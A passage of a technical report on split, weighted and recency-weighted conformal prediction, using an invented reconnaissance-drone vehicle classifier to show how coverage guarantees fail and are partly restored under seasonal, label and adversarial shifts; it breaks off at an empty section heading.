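# Weighted, adaptive and online conformal prediction for changing battlefield data

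## What does conformal prediction promise, and how does a battlefield break it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around the output of a predictive model. For a classifier, this margin is a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at a rate the user chose beforehand, say 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Much of the later interest arose because the method works on top of any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. With a poor model, the lists still contain the true label 90% of the time, but they are longer.

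The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the cases used to set the length of the lists. In a war, they can quickly stop doing so when snow falls, the unit moves to another theatre, someone fits a different camera to the drone, or the enemy changes how it hides its vehicles. Weighted conformal prediction addresses this by giving old examples more or less weight depending on how common similar inputs have become. Adaptive and online conformal prediction adjust the error level each time a true label arrives. This section explains the original guarantee first, because it is needed to understand what these methods restore.

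### From scores to a prediction set

This report uses one invented example throughout. A reconnaissance drone carries a classifier with six labels: tank, infantry fighting vehicle, artillery, truck, ambulance and civilian car. A look is one classification of an object. A miss is a prediction set that leaves out the true label, and the user accepts a miss rate of α = 0.1.

The simplest recipe is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled images into a part for training the network and a part, the calibration set, that stays out of training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, give the steps, here with 99 calibration images:

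1. Train the classifier and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits image x worse. A common choice, and one that Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tried on frames from drone video, is one minus the softmax value. (The softmax turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one per label.)
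2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 calibration images.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where n is the number of calibration images and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold q̂ is the 90th smallest score. Say it comes out at 0.85.
4. For every new look, list each label whose score is at most q̂. With q̂ = 0.85, that means each label with a softmax value of at least 0.15.

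An object with softmax values of 0.52 for tank, 0.31 for infantry fighting vehicle and less than 0.10 for everything else gets the set {tank, infantry fighting vehicle}. One with 0.38 for truck, 0.29 for ambulance and 0.20 for civilian car gets all three labels, which should worry an operator. Pourkamali-Anaraki points out that this score can also produce an empty set if the threshold is strict and no label reaches it.

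### Why the rate comes out at 90%

The new object's true label has a score, even though nobody knows that label yet. Together with the 99 calibration scores, this makes 100 scores. If no two are equal and the 100 labelled images are exchangeable, the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each rank from smallest to largest. Exchangeable means that shuffling the labelled images would leave their joint probability unchanged.

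If the new example's score has rank 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so q̂, the 90th smallest calibration score, lies above it and the prediction set contains the true label. If it has rank 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, including q̂, and the set does not contain the true label. The chance that the set contains the true label is therefore 90 in 100.

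With n calibration images, the same counting gives a coverage of ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1). Rounding up keeps coverage at or above 1 − α and adds less than 1/(n + 1). For n = 99, the general bounds are therefore 0.90 and 0.91, and coverage equals the lower bound because no rounding is needed. Equal scores can only raise coverage, and the upper bound then no longer applies. With eight images or fewer, the formula requires one more score than there are calibration images, so the only valid set is all six labels.

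The proof relies only on the shuffling, so it holds however good the network is, whatever the images show, and for any n that meets that minimum. Textbook theorems usually assume independent draws from one distribution, which is more than the proof needs, but even the weaker condition is easy to violate. If all 99 calibration images are frames from one pass over one convoy, and the next image shows a different convoy, there is no reason to expect the new score to rank like the others, whether or not the season has changed.

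### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the look. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

The 90% guarantee holds on average across images, not for the particular image on the screen. The average includes both tanks on an open road at noon and half-hidden shapes at dusk, and nearly all the misses can fall on the hard images. Angelopoulos and colleagues' book includes an impossibility result for guaranteeing 90% on every possible image when the features vary continuously.

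The coverage guarantee also doesn't hold for each class separately. Suppose ambulances make up 2% of looks. A system that misses every ambulance and covers 92% of everything else still has 90% coverage overall. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift and Long-tailed Data* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) measured something close to this on a dataset of plant photographs in which 80% of the classes supply only 11% of the images. With one network and the simple softmax score, overall coverage was 0.899, but the average of the per-class coverages was 0.505, and 72% of classes fell short of 90%. Noise doesn't explain an average that low, though it surely explains some of the shortfalls, since a class with only a handful of test images falls below 90% after one miss.

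Once the drone leaves with a particular threshold, its true coverage is fixed, but the value varies from one calibration set to the next. For independent images it follows a Beta distribution, which for 99 images and α = 0.1 has parameters 90 and 10. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. Roughly one calibration set in seventeen yields a true coverage below 0.85, even when nothing has gone wrong. With 999 images, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.01. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also cautions about this variation in real deployments, especially those with little data to spare, and says the guarantees may not hold at all when the distribution shifts.

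### Kinds of change

When the data change and a fielded system keeps its old q̂, coverage becomes the probability, under the new conditions, that the true label's score is at or below q̂. Coverage may fall, stay the same, or rise if the new conditions are easier. The rank argument no longer guarantees a level of coverage in any of these cases.

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. The drone's calibration images come mostly from summer, with a few from winter, but in January almost every image has snow in it. A snowy image of a tank still shows a tank, but such images are now far more common, and the network handles them badly.

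Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class's appearance does not. This could happen when the drone moves from a supply road to a sector under armoured assault. Suppose the fixed threshold covers 78% of tanks and 93% of everything else. When tanks make up 20% of looks, overall coverage is 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.90. When they make up 70%, coverage falls to 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.825, even though the network performs as well on each class as before.

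Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, if the enemy starts painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, an image whose correct label was "ambulance" in spring should be labeled "truck" in autumn. Reweighting old images cannot fix this, because their labels reflect the old relation.

A target type missing from the label list is a different problem from all of these. If the enemy fields an armed ground robot, even a set with all six labels misses the true one, so no threshold helps. If such robots make up 5% of looks, 90% coverage on the rest gives 85.5% coverage overall.

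In a real campaign, these changes happen together. A winter invasion can bring snow and more tanks in the same week, and soon afterwards wrecked tanks, which may or may not need their own label.

### How much coverage goes missing

In 2023, Kasa and Taylor ran the standard large-scale test on ordinary photographs. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on half of the validation images of ImageNet, the usual 1,000-class benchmark, and then applied them to altered versions of the benchmark. On ImageNet-V2, whose makers copied the original collection process as closely as they could, coverage was only 77% to 84%, depending on the network, for the two scores that produce short lists. On drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, coverage was 58% for their most accurate network with the simple softmax score.

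The results on image corruptions are more useful for a drone. Kasa and Taylor took the corrupted images from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying common visual corruptions to ImageNet pictures at levels from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). The table gives coverage for the simple softmax score with a 90% target. ViT-B is a larger and more accurate network than ResNet-50, which is older.

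| Network and corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, brightness | 0.871 | 0.840 | 0.756 |
| ResNet-50, motion blur | 0.809 | 0.533 | 0.245 |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.073 |
| ViT-B, brightness | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.822 |
| ViT-B, motion blur | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.542 |
| ViT-B, contrast | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.280 |

A better network clearly gives some protection, but only up to a point. Another score, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the softmax values from the most likely label downwards until it reaches the candidate label. It often held coverage much better, but with larger sets. Under the contrast corruption, one network kept 98% coverage with sets that averaged 216 labels. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found the same trade-off in large pretrained vision models. APS kept its coverage under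 shift by listing many more classes, while a variant that penalises long lists lost coverage.

Newer tests on overhead imagery are fewer and concern land use, not vehicles. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) sorted satellite images by world region and calibrated thresholds on one region at a time. The worst-served region fell below target even where overall coverage was above 90%. Worst-case coverage was lower after calibrating on regions with plenty of data, such as Europe and the Americas, than after calibrating on a region with little data, which produced larger sets. An army that calibrates on a large archive from one theatre could have the same problem. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used satellite images with 62 land-use classes to test a method built for this geographic problem. The method reached 88.6% coverage against a 90% target, with a median of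 about seven labels per set, and Asia and Europe remained harder than the other regions.

Coverage can also fail when the mix of classes or domains changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a test set so that only the class frequencies differed from the calibration data, and coverage no longer held, as expected from the tank arithmetic. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) mixed images from 26 domains in varying proportions. Standard conformal prediction fell short of the target coverage in some of the mixtures. Calibrating for the worst domain maintained coverage in all of them but far exceeded the target, which in practice makes the lists longer than necessary.

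The size of a change alone probably doesn't show how much coverage will be lost, judging by a study from outside imaging. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks that spanned the COVID-19 pandemic. On the tasks where coverage failed catastrophically, the scores had shifted a long way, by 0.68 to 0.96 on a 0-to-1 scale that is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. But the study's proxy for a model's vulnerability was only weakly related to the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.29 that could easily be chance. A model facing a small change may therefore still be fragile, so having seen only light snow so far is a weak reason to trust an old threshold.

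All of these shifts were either accidental or designed by an experimenter. An enemy can also tamper with inputs on purpose, which breaks exchangeability too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Trials on military-type imagery

Defence researchers have started to use conformal prediction, mostly to show that it works under stable conditions. *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, applied it to object detection in satellite images and in drone images of floating objects, with surveillance and reconnaissance in mind. The study used a small network suited to a lightweight satellite, and conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that can limit the share of objects the detector misses. That matters for the six-label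 drone, since an object the detector misses gets no prediction set. The targets were modest, with tolerated error rates of 30% to 50% on the satellite images and 10% to 30% on the drone images. In both models, some real objects scored near zero. Copley and colleagues' conference slides list monitoring of data drift as future work.

*Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) builds prediction sets for automatic target recognition from synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes. Its setting is realistic because it uses only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration, and because it includes open-set problems, in which some targets belong to none of the listed classes. Guo's *Enhancing Multi-modal Automatic Target Recognition using Out-of-Distribution Exploitation (MATRODE)* starts from the problem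 that recognition models trained offline degrade on unfamiliar data, and combines optical, infrared, acoustic and radar data with conformal prediction. By contrast, Pourkamali-Anaraki's drone-video study draws calibration and test images from one dataset, so the close match to the target coverage that it reports is expected under the theorem.

The closest thing to a field test of shift comes from search and rescue (SAR) robotics. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa et al., 2026) calibrated a terrain classifier on simulated images of a disaster arena and tested it on photographs of the real one. Accuracy fell only from 60% to 58%. Split conformal prediction and a weighted version both kept their coverage, but they did so by returning all four terrain classes for every image, a failure that the coverage figure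 alone would have hidden. The classifier's probabilities were clustered so tightly at the extremes that there was no useful threshold between them.

No published experiment seems to have calibrated a fixed threshold on military vehicles in one season or theatre and then counted the misses in another. This is probably in part because public radar images of military vehicles are scarce. Any estimate of how much coverage would be lost on infrared or radar targets is therefore a guess based on results from photographs and land-use maps.

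### Project Maven in the snow

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision, provides field evidence of the underlying problem, although the evidence concerns accuracy rather than coverage. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, relaying a Defense One report, says the programme's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East.

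Project Maven did much worse elsewhere. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which ruled them out for battle damage assessment, or judging what a strike hit and with what effect. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow.

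These numbers come from journalists, some at second hand, and they measure different things, so the 80% on Middle Eastern video and the 30% on Ukrainian tanks are not directly comparable. Still, the separate accounts agree that accuracy fell, and they agree on the causes. Nobody has published coverage figures for Maven, and there is no sign that it produces prediction sets. Kasa and Taylor found that coverage under shift generally rises and falls with the network's accuracy, so if a classifier lost half its accuracy, prediction sets built with a fixed threshold would very likely miss the true label far more than 10% of the time.

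The remedy in Ukraine was new data. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images and had the contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. Detection scores began to recover, though she told The Wire China that this took time. A conformal threshold would also have needed recalculating, because q̂ is a cut-off on one particular network's scores and does not carry over to the retrained network. In the medical-imaging study on pitfalls, recalibrating on 1,000 images with true labels from the new domain brought coverage back to target.

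## What does reweighting guarantee when only the inputs change?

Recalibrating on new images works, but labelling them during a war takes time and people. Weighted conformal prediction instead reweights the labelled images already in the archive. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes.

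### Setting the threshold with weights

The weight of an image x is its likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common such images are in deployment divided by how common they are in calibration. Suppose a drone has 1,000 calibration images, 100 of them with snow, and now flies in January, when 80% of its images have snow. If nothing else has changed, so that new snow images resemble the old ones and new summer images do too, we need only two weights, one for snow images and one for summer images.

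| Image type | Calibration images | Share of deployment | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 900 | 20% | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 200 |
| Snow | 100 | 80% | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 800 |

For each new look, the method takes four steps:

1. Add the weights of all the calibration images and of the look itself. For a snowy look this gives 1,000 + 8 = 1,008.
2. Divide each weight by that total. A calibration image with snow gets a share of 0.0079, a summer image gets 0.0002, and the look gets 0.0079.
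3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares from the bottom. The score at which the running total reaches 1 − α = 0.9 is the weighted quantile, and it serves as the threshold.
4. List every label whose score is at most the threshold.

The score for the look itself is unknown because its true label is unknown. The method treats that score as infinitely large, so the calibration images' shares must reach 0.9 without the look's own share. If all weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

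Without weights, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores. Say this is 0.85 again, and that 828 summer scores (92%) and 73 snow scores (73%) are at or below it. In January that threshold would cover about 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 77% of looks. The weighted running total at 0.85 is only (184 + 584) / 1,008 = 0.76, so the threshold has to rise. Suppose the total first reaches 0.90 at a score of 0.95, where 882 summer scores and 89 snow scores are at or below the threshold and the total is (196 + 712) / 1,008 = 0.90. A label then needs a softmax value of only 0.05, instead of 0.15, to make the list, so the lists get longer, as they should when the network handles snow badly.

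### Why the weights bring back 90%

Suppose we pool the 1,000 calibration images with the new look, each with its true label, without knowing which one is the look. If nothing has shifted, each image has a 1/1,001 probability of being the look. After the shift, a snowy image is more likely to be the look than a summer one, and the likelihood ratio gives the exact odds.

Suppose image A is the look and image B is in the calibration set. The probability of this arrangement contains A's deployment probability times B's calibration probability. If the images swap places, it contains B's deployment probability times A's calibration probability. The other factors are the same, so the odds that A rather than B is the look are w(A) to w(B). Each image is therefore the look with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights, which is its share from step 2.

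The look's score is therefore a random draw from the pile with those shares as probabilities, and it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the pile's weighted 90% quantile. This still holds when infinity replaces the unknown score, because raising a score that is above the quantile leaves the quantile unchanged, and raising any other score can't lower it. The guarantee holds for every possible pile, so it also holds on average.

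Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable when their joint density is the product of one weight function per data point and a factor that does not depend on the order of the points. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight function equals 1.

We need the covariate-shift assumption when we swap A and B. The probability of a labelled image is the probability of the image times the probability of the label given the image. The second factor cancels only if it is the same in deployment as in calibration.

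Reweighting guarantees marginal coverage of at least 90%, but not 90% coverage for snowy images or ambulances separately. It also gives no useful upper limit on coverage. Without weights, each score moves the running total by only 1/(n + 1), which keeps coverage close to the target. With weights, a single heavily weighted image can move the total much further, so coverage can be well above 90% and the lists correspondingly longer.

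### The airfoil experiment

The original test used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, with five features such as angle of attack. Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the sound level with linear regression, so their prediction sets were intervals instead of lists. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift by resampling the test points with probabilities they chose, so they knew the true ratio. The target coverage was 90%.

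| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated ratio | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from one split to the next because weighting reduced the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. The usual rule of thumb estimates it as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. When Tibshirani and colleagues reran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only that many calibration points, the spread of coverage was nearly identical to that of the weighted method.

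For the drone, the formula gives 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²), or about 155. So the 1,000 archived images are worth roughly as much as 155 labelled images from January, mostly because of the 100 with snow.

### When one look outweighs the archive

The weights can become far more extreme. Suppose marshland makes up 0.1% of calibration, which is one image in 1,000, and 20% of deployment. Its weight is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, while every other image has a weight of about 0.8. The calibration weights still add up to 1,000, so a look at a marsh has a share of 200 / 1,200 = 0.17. The calibration images together have only the remaining 0.83, so the running total never reaches the 0.9 required when α = 0.1, and the prediction set contains all six labels. At this α, the same happens whenever the look's weight is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight.

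The guarantee still holds, but the operator learns nothing from one look in five. An operator may well prefer learning nothing to getting a short list that omits the correct answer.

The lone marsh image also affects the other looks. It holds a fifth of the calibration weight, and the remaining 999 images can't reach 0.9 without it, so the threshold for a look at an ordinary road is never lower than that one image's score. If that image happened to be blurred, the lists would grow for every look. The effective sample size of the 1,000 images is about 25. Doubling the archive to 2,000 images, two of them of marshes, would lower the marsh look's share of the weight to 0.09 and make its threshold finite again, but the threshold would depend on just two photographs. Adding labelled images of marshes would help much more than enlarging the archive with the same mix of images.

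### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled images

Most changes don't divide images into two groups as easily as snow does. The standard method for these is a domain classifier, a model trained on old images labeled 0 and deployment images labeled 1 to estimate the probability p that an image comes from deployment. The odds p / (1 − p) are proportional to the likelihood ratio, and the unknown constant cancels when each weight is divided by the total.

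This is the method's main military attraction. The domain classifier needs to know where an image came from, which the drone records anyway, and not what it shows. A few days of flying could supply the new images without a single label. (Weighting images by recency, or adjusting the scores themselves without labels, are different methods with different guarantees.)

In the airfoil test, both logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible model, gave 91.0% coverage. The random forests sometimes estimated the probability that a point came from the test set as exactly 1, which would make its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. The test, on data with five features, was an easy case because the artificial shift had exactly the form that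 logistic regression assumes.

Reweighting is harder with images because a neural network could probably distinguish July from January with near certainty by colour alone, and most of the archive would then get almost no weight. For a related setting, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for a simple variable that drives the change, such as ground cover. The snow example does this, and it is correct only if the distribution of images within each kind of ground cover stays the same. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes an algorithm for inputs with many dimensions that avoids estimating the ratio.

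Errors in the ratio lower the guarantee. Lei and Candès proved that marginal coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error of the weights, taken over the calibration distribution. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites the bound in this form. Suppose the drone team believes that 60% of looks contain snow, but the true figure is 80%. The weights become 0.44 for looks without snow and 6 for looks with snow, instead of 0.22 and 8. The bound is then ½ × (0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.20, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 70%.

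The actual loss of coverage is usually smaller than the worst-case bound. If the team's threshold covers 96% of summer looks and 86% of snowy ones, which averages 90% in the mix it believes in, the true coverage is 88%. The loss is smaller because, as Pournaderi shows, errors in the weights affect coverage only when they go together with high or low scores. In a simulation with a logistic model of the right form, the loss from such errors was 4 to 28 times smaller than the worst-case bound. But a unit in the field can't measure this loss without labels, so it can guarantee only the worst case.

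### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The true coverage of a fixed threshold, called training-conditional coverage, varies with the calibration set used to compute the threshold, and weighting makes it vary more. With an effective sample size of 155, the standard deviation of this coverage is about 0.024, compared with 0.01 for 1,000 equally weighted images.

Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, derived limits on how far it can fall. With m calibration images, a largest ratio B and confidence 1 − δ, the miss rate stays below

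α + (√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) × √(B/m),

where C is a constant whose value nobody knows. For the drone, with B = 8, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the known part alone adds 0.75 to the miss rate. The formula shows how the problem grows with the largest weight, but it can't certify a real system of this size.

Pournaderi's 2026 preprint gives a bound without unknown constants. A threshold that is too low lies below a fixed point in the distribution of deployment scores, which can happen only if an average of independent, bounded terms strays from its expected value. A single standard inequality limits the chance of that. The bound's leading term depends on the average ratio over the fraction α of deployment where the ratio is highest, rather than on the single largest ratio.

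To be 95% sure that its calibration set gives at least 90% coverage, the drone would have to set the weighted quantile at 97.1% rather than 90%, according to Pournaderi's formula. With 1,000 equally weighted images, 92.4% would be enough. At 97.1%, the threshold is about the fourth-highest score among the 100 snow images, so a few unusual photographs could determine it.

Pournaderi also simulated shifts on four public datasets. The plain weighted quantile fell short of its target for 47% to 53% of calibration sets, as expected of a method that is right on average, and many of the shortfalls were small. With the raised target, at most 0.3% of calibration sets fell short, but the intervals were wider. Under the stronger shifts, they widened by 9% to 78% when Pournaderi used the tighter of two formulas for raising the target. All four datasets were tables of numbers, so we don't know how much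 longer lists of vehicle types would become.

An older alternative by Park and colleagues randomly discards images so that the rest resemble deployment, keeping each one with probability w(x)/B. In the drone example, this keeps all 100 snow images and about 25 of the 900 summer ones, leaving about 125 scores for an exact binomial calculation. That calculation allows six scores above the threshold, which means aiming for about 95% coverage. Pournaderi found that this approach tends to do better when the highest ratios apply to a large part of deployment, as they do with snow, while the weighted quantile does better with rare conditions and many calibration images. The drawback is that two analysts with the same archive will get different thresholds because the images are discarded at random.

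### Capping the weights

One fix for very large weights is to cap them at some level B. Capping removes some of the weight needed to match deployment conditions, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows how to correct for this. The missing amount is 1 minus the average capped ratio over calibration inputs, which a team can estimate without labels. Raising the coverage target by that amount, plus a margin for estimation error, restores the guarantee.

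Wang and Goel cap the ratio while estimating it, instead of estimating first and cutting afterwards. This makes the estimate more stable, and the number of images needed depends on the cap rather than on how extreme the true ratio is. They also limit how far coverage can exceed the target, so the method can't succeed just by listing every possible answer. They report tighter and more stable coverage than plain weighting on synthetic data and on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. However, the fitting can be hard, because even for simple linear models the cap removes the convexity that makes the uncapped problem easy to solve.

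Capping helps when the overweighted images are a small part of deployment. In Pournaderi's running example, a group makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new, so its ratio is about 21. Capping that ratio at 5 lowers coverage by 0.8 percentage points. Capping doesn't solve the problem for the marsh, where cutting the weight from 200 to 20 lowers coverage by 0.001 × 180 = 0.18. Making up that loss would mean raising the 90% target by 18 points, to more than 100%, so the system would again list all six labels, this time for every look.

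### When the class frequencies change

Under label shift, such as when the drone moves to a sector with more tanks, the weights should depend on the label. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, point to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) for this case. Each image's weight is its class's share of the deployment data divided by that class's share of the calibration data. If tanks make up 20% of calibration images and 70% of deployment images, each tank image gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 and every other image gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

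The pile argument works as before, except that the appearance of each class now cancels. The look's own weight now depends on its label, which is unknown, so the system tries each of the six labels in turn. It gives the look that label's weight, computes a threshold and keeps the label if its score passes. With 1,000 calibration images, 200 of them tanks, the effective sample size is about 390.

The new class frequencies also have to come from unlabelled looks. Suppose that in calibration the network answered "tank" for 80% of tanks and 5% of everything else, and in the new sector it answers "tank" for 57.5% of looks. If the tank share is t, then 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.575, which gives t = 0.7. With six labels this becomes six equations, which have a stable solution only if the network tells the classes apart reasonably well.

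The estimate fails if the appearance changes too. If snow cuts the network's hit rate on tanks from 80% to 60%, it labels only 43.5% of looks "tank", and the same equation gives a tank share of 51%, although the true share is still 70%. Tanks then get too little weight while the network misses more of them.

A team also has to decide whether label shift or covariate shift fits, because the two assumptions can give different answers. Suppose a blurred outline was a tank one time in three when tanks made up 20% of looks. If tanks rise to 70% of looks, the same outline is a tank 82% of the time under label shift, but still one time in three under covariate shift. A team can't confirm the covariate-shift assumption from unlabelled images, since any new mix of familiar inputs is compatible with it.

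### Decoys, camouflage and inputs with no precedent

Decoys can violate the assumption that only the inputs change. Suppose 30% of looks are of tank-shaped objects, and in the calibration set these were all tanks. The enemy then moves half the tanks elsewhere and replaces them with trucks whose plywood turrets make them look identical in the images. The mix of inputs hasn't changed, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 for every image. A perfect domain classifier would find no difference between the old and new images, and the threshold would stay the same.

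If the sets covered 90% of looks of every kind before, and never list "truck" for a tank-shaped object, coverage on those objects falls to 45%. Overall coverage is then 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 76.5%. Weights based on the images alone can't be guaranteed to repair this. Camouflage that makes a gun look like a familiar truck lowers coverage on truck-shaped objects in the same way. Barber and Tibshirani say that one can't rely on weighted conformal prediction or its relatives under arbitrary and unknown shifts.

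New camouflage can also produce images unlike anything in the archive. The theorem requires that any kind of input that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in calibration. For inputs that could not have, the ratio divides by zero and there are no old scores to weight. If 10% of looks are like this and the system recognises them, it can list all six labels for each and keep overall coverage at about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 91%. If it treats them as ordinary looks and its label sets never include the true label, coverage is 81%.

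A good domain classifier offers some protection against new camouflage, but none against a perfect decoy. It should give a strange image a probability close to 1, which produces a weight so large that the method returns the full list of labels. Capping the weights removes this protection unless the coverage target is raised to compensate.

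## How much coverage is lost when the change is not known?

Likelihood-ratio weights work only when the user knows how the mix of inputs has changed, which is often not the case. Without that knowledge, the user may accept some loss of coverage and limit it, or lengthen the lists beforehand to allow for a range of possible changes.

### Trusting recent images more

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues weight each calibration image by how much the user trusts it, typically based on its age. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and the user must fix them without looking at the data. The new look gets a weight of 1, and the threshold is again a weighted quantile.

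Suppose the drone keeps receiving labels, so its archive runs up to the previous look, and each image's weight falls by 1% per look. The latest archived image has a weight of 0.99, one from 100 looks ago has 0.37, and one from 500 looks ago has less than 0.01. In a long archive, these weights add up to 99, and the effective sample size is 199.

Coverage is then at least 90% minus

Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ),

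where w̃ᵢ is image i's share of the total weight, R is the list of all the scores including the look's, and Rⁱ is the same list after image i and the look trade places. The d stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If snow appears in 10% of images in one month and 80% in another, and nothing else differs, the distance between the months is 0.7.

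The proof relies on the swap. A score is strange if it lies above the weighted 90% quantile of the whole list. Strange scores hold at most 10% of the weight, so a place picked at random, with the shares as probabilities, holds a strange score at most 10% of the time. The swap moves the look to that place. If this doesn't change the distribution of the list, the look is strange, and therefore missed, at most 10% of the time. If it does, the probability of a miss can rise by at most the total variation distance.

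If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage. If the looks are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average distance between the old images and the new look.

### How slow the drift has to be

Suppose the looks are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per look. The distribution k looks ago is then at most kε from the current one. With weights that fall by 1% per look, the average age is 99 looks and the coverage loss is at most 2 × 99 × ε, which Barber and colleagues round up to 2ε/0.01. For ε = 0.0001 the loss is at most 2 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 88%. For ε = 0.001 it is at most 20 points, which lowers the guarantee to 70%. If snow rises steadily from 10% to 80% of looks, ε is 0.0001 when the rise takes 7,000 looks and 0.001 when it takes 700.

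Weights that fall faster reduce the possible loss but leave fewer images to set the threshold. For a very long archive, the same formula gives these values:

| Fall in weight per look | Effective sample size | Largest loss, ε = 0.0001 | Largest loss, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 0.20 | No useful limit |
| 1% | 199 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 39 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Reducing the weights by 10% per look is already too fast for 90% coverage. The look being predicted then holds at least a tenth of the total weight, so every list contains all six labels, as it did for the marsh.

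The coverage loss adds to the miss rate, which matters for users who want very few misses. A loss of 0.02 raises a 10% miss rate to 12%, but triples a 1% miss rate to 3%.

Sudden changes are much harder to handle. If everything changed k looks ago, the limit on the coverage loss is 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.90 after 10 looks and 0.37 after 100. The drone needs about 230 labelled looks from the new conditions before the limit drops below 0.10, so the theorem guarantees almost no coverage on the first day of an offensive.

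The bound is less pessimistic than it looks because it depends on how much the scores change, not the images. A July photograph can differ from a January one in nearly every pixel and still get a similar score. In the snow example, the old threshold's coverage differed by only 19 percentage points between summer and snow. If the two score distributions are 0.2 apart, a rise in snow of 0.1 percentage points per look moves the scores by only 0.0002 per look, and the largest loss of coverage falls from 0.20 to 0.04. But nobody can measure the distance between the score distributions in new conditions without true labels.

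### What recency weights did in tests

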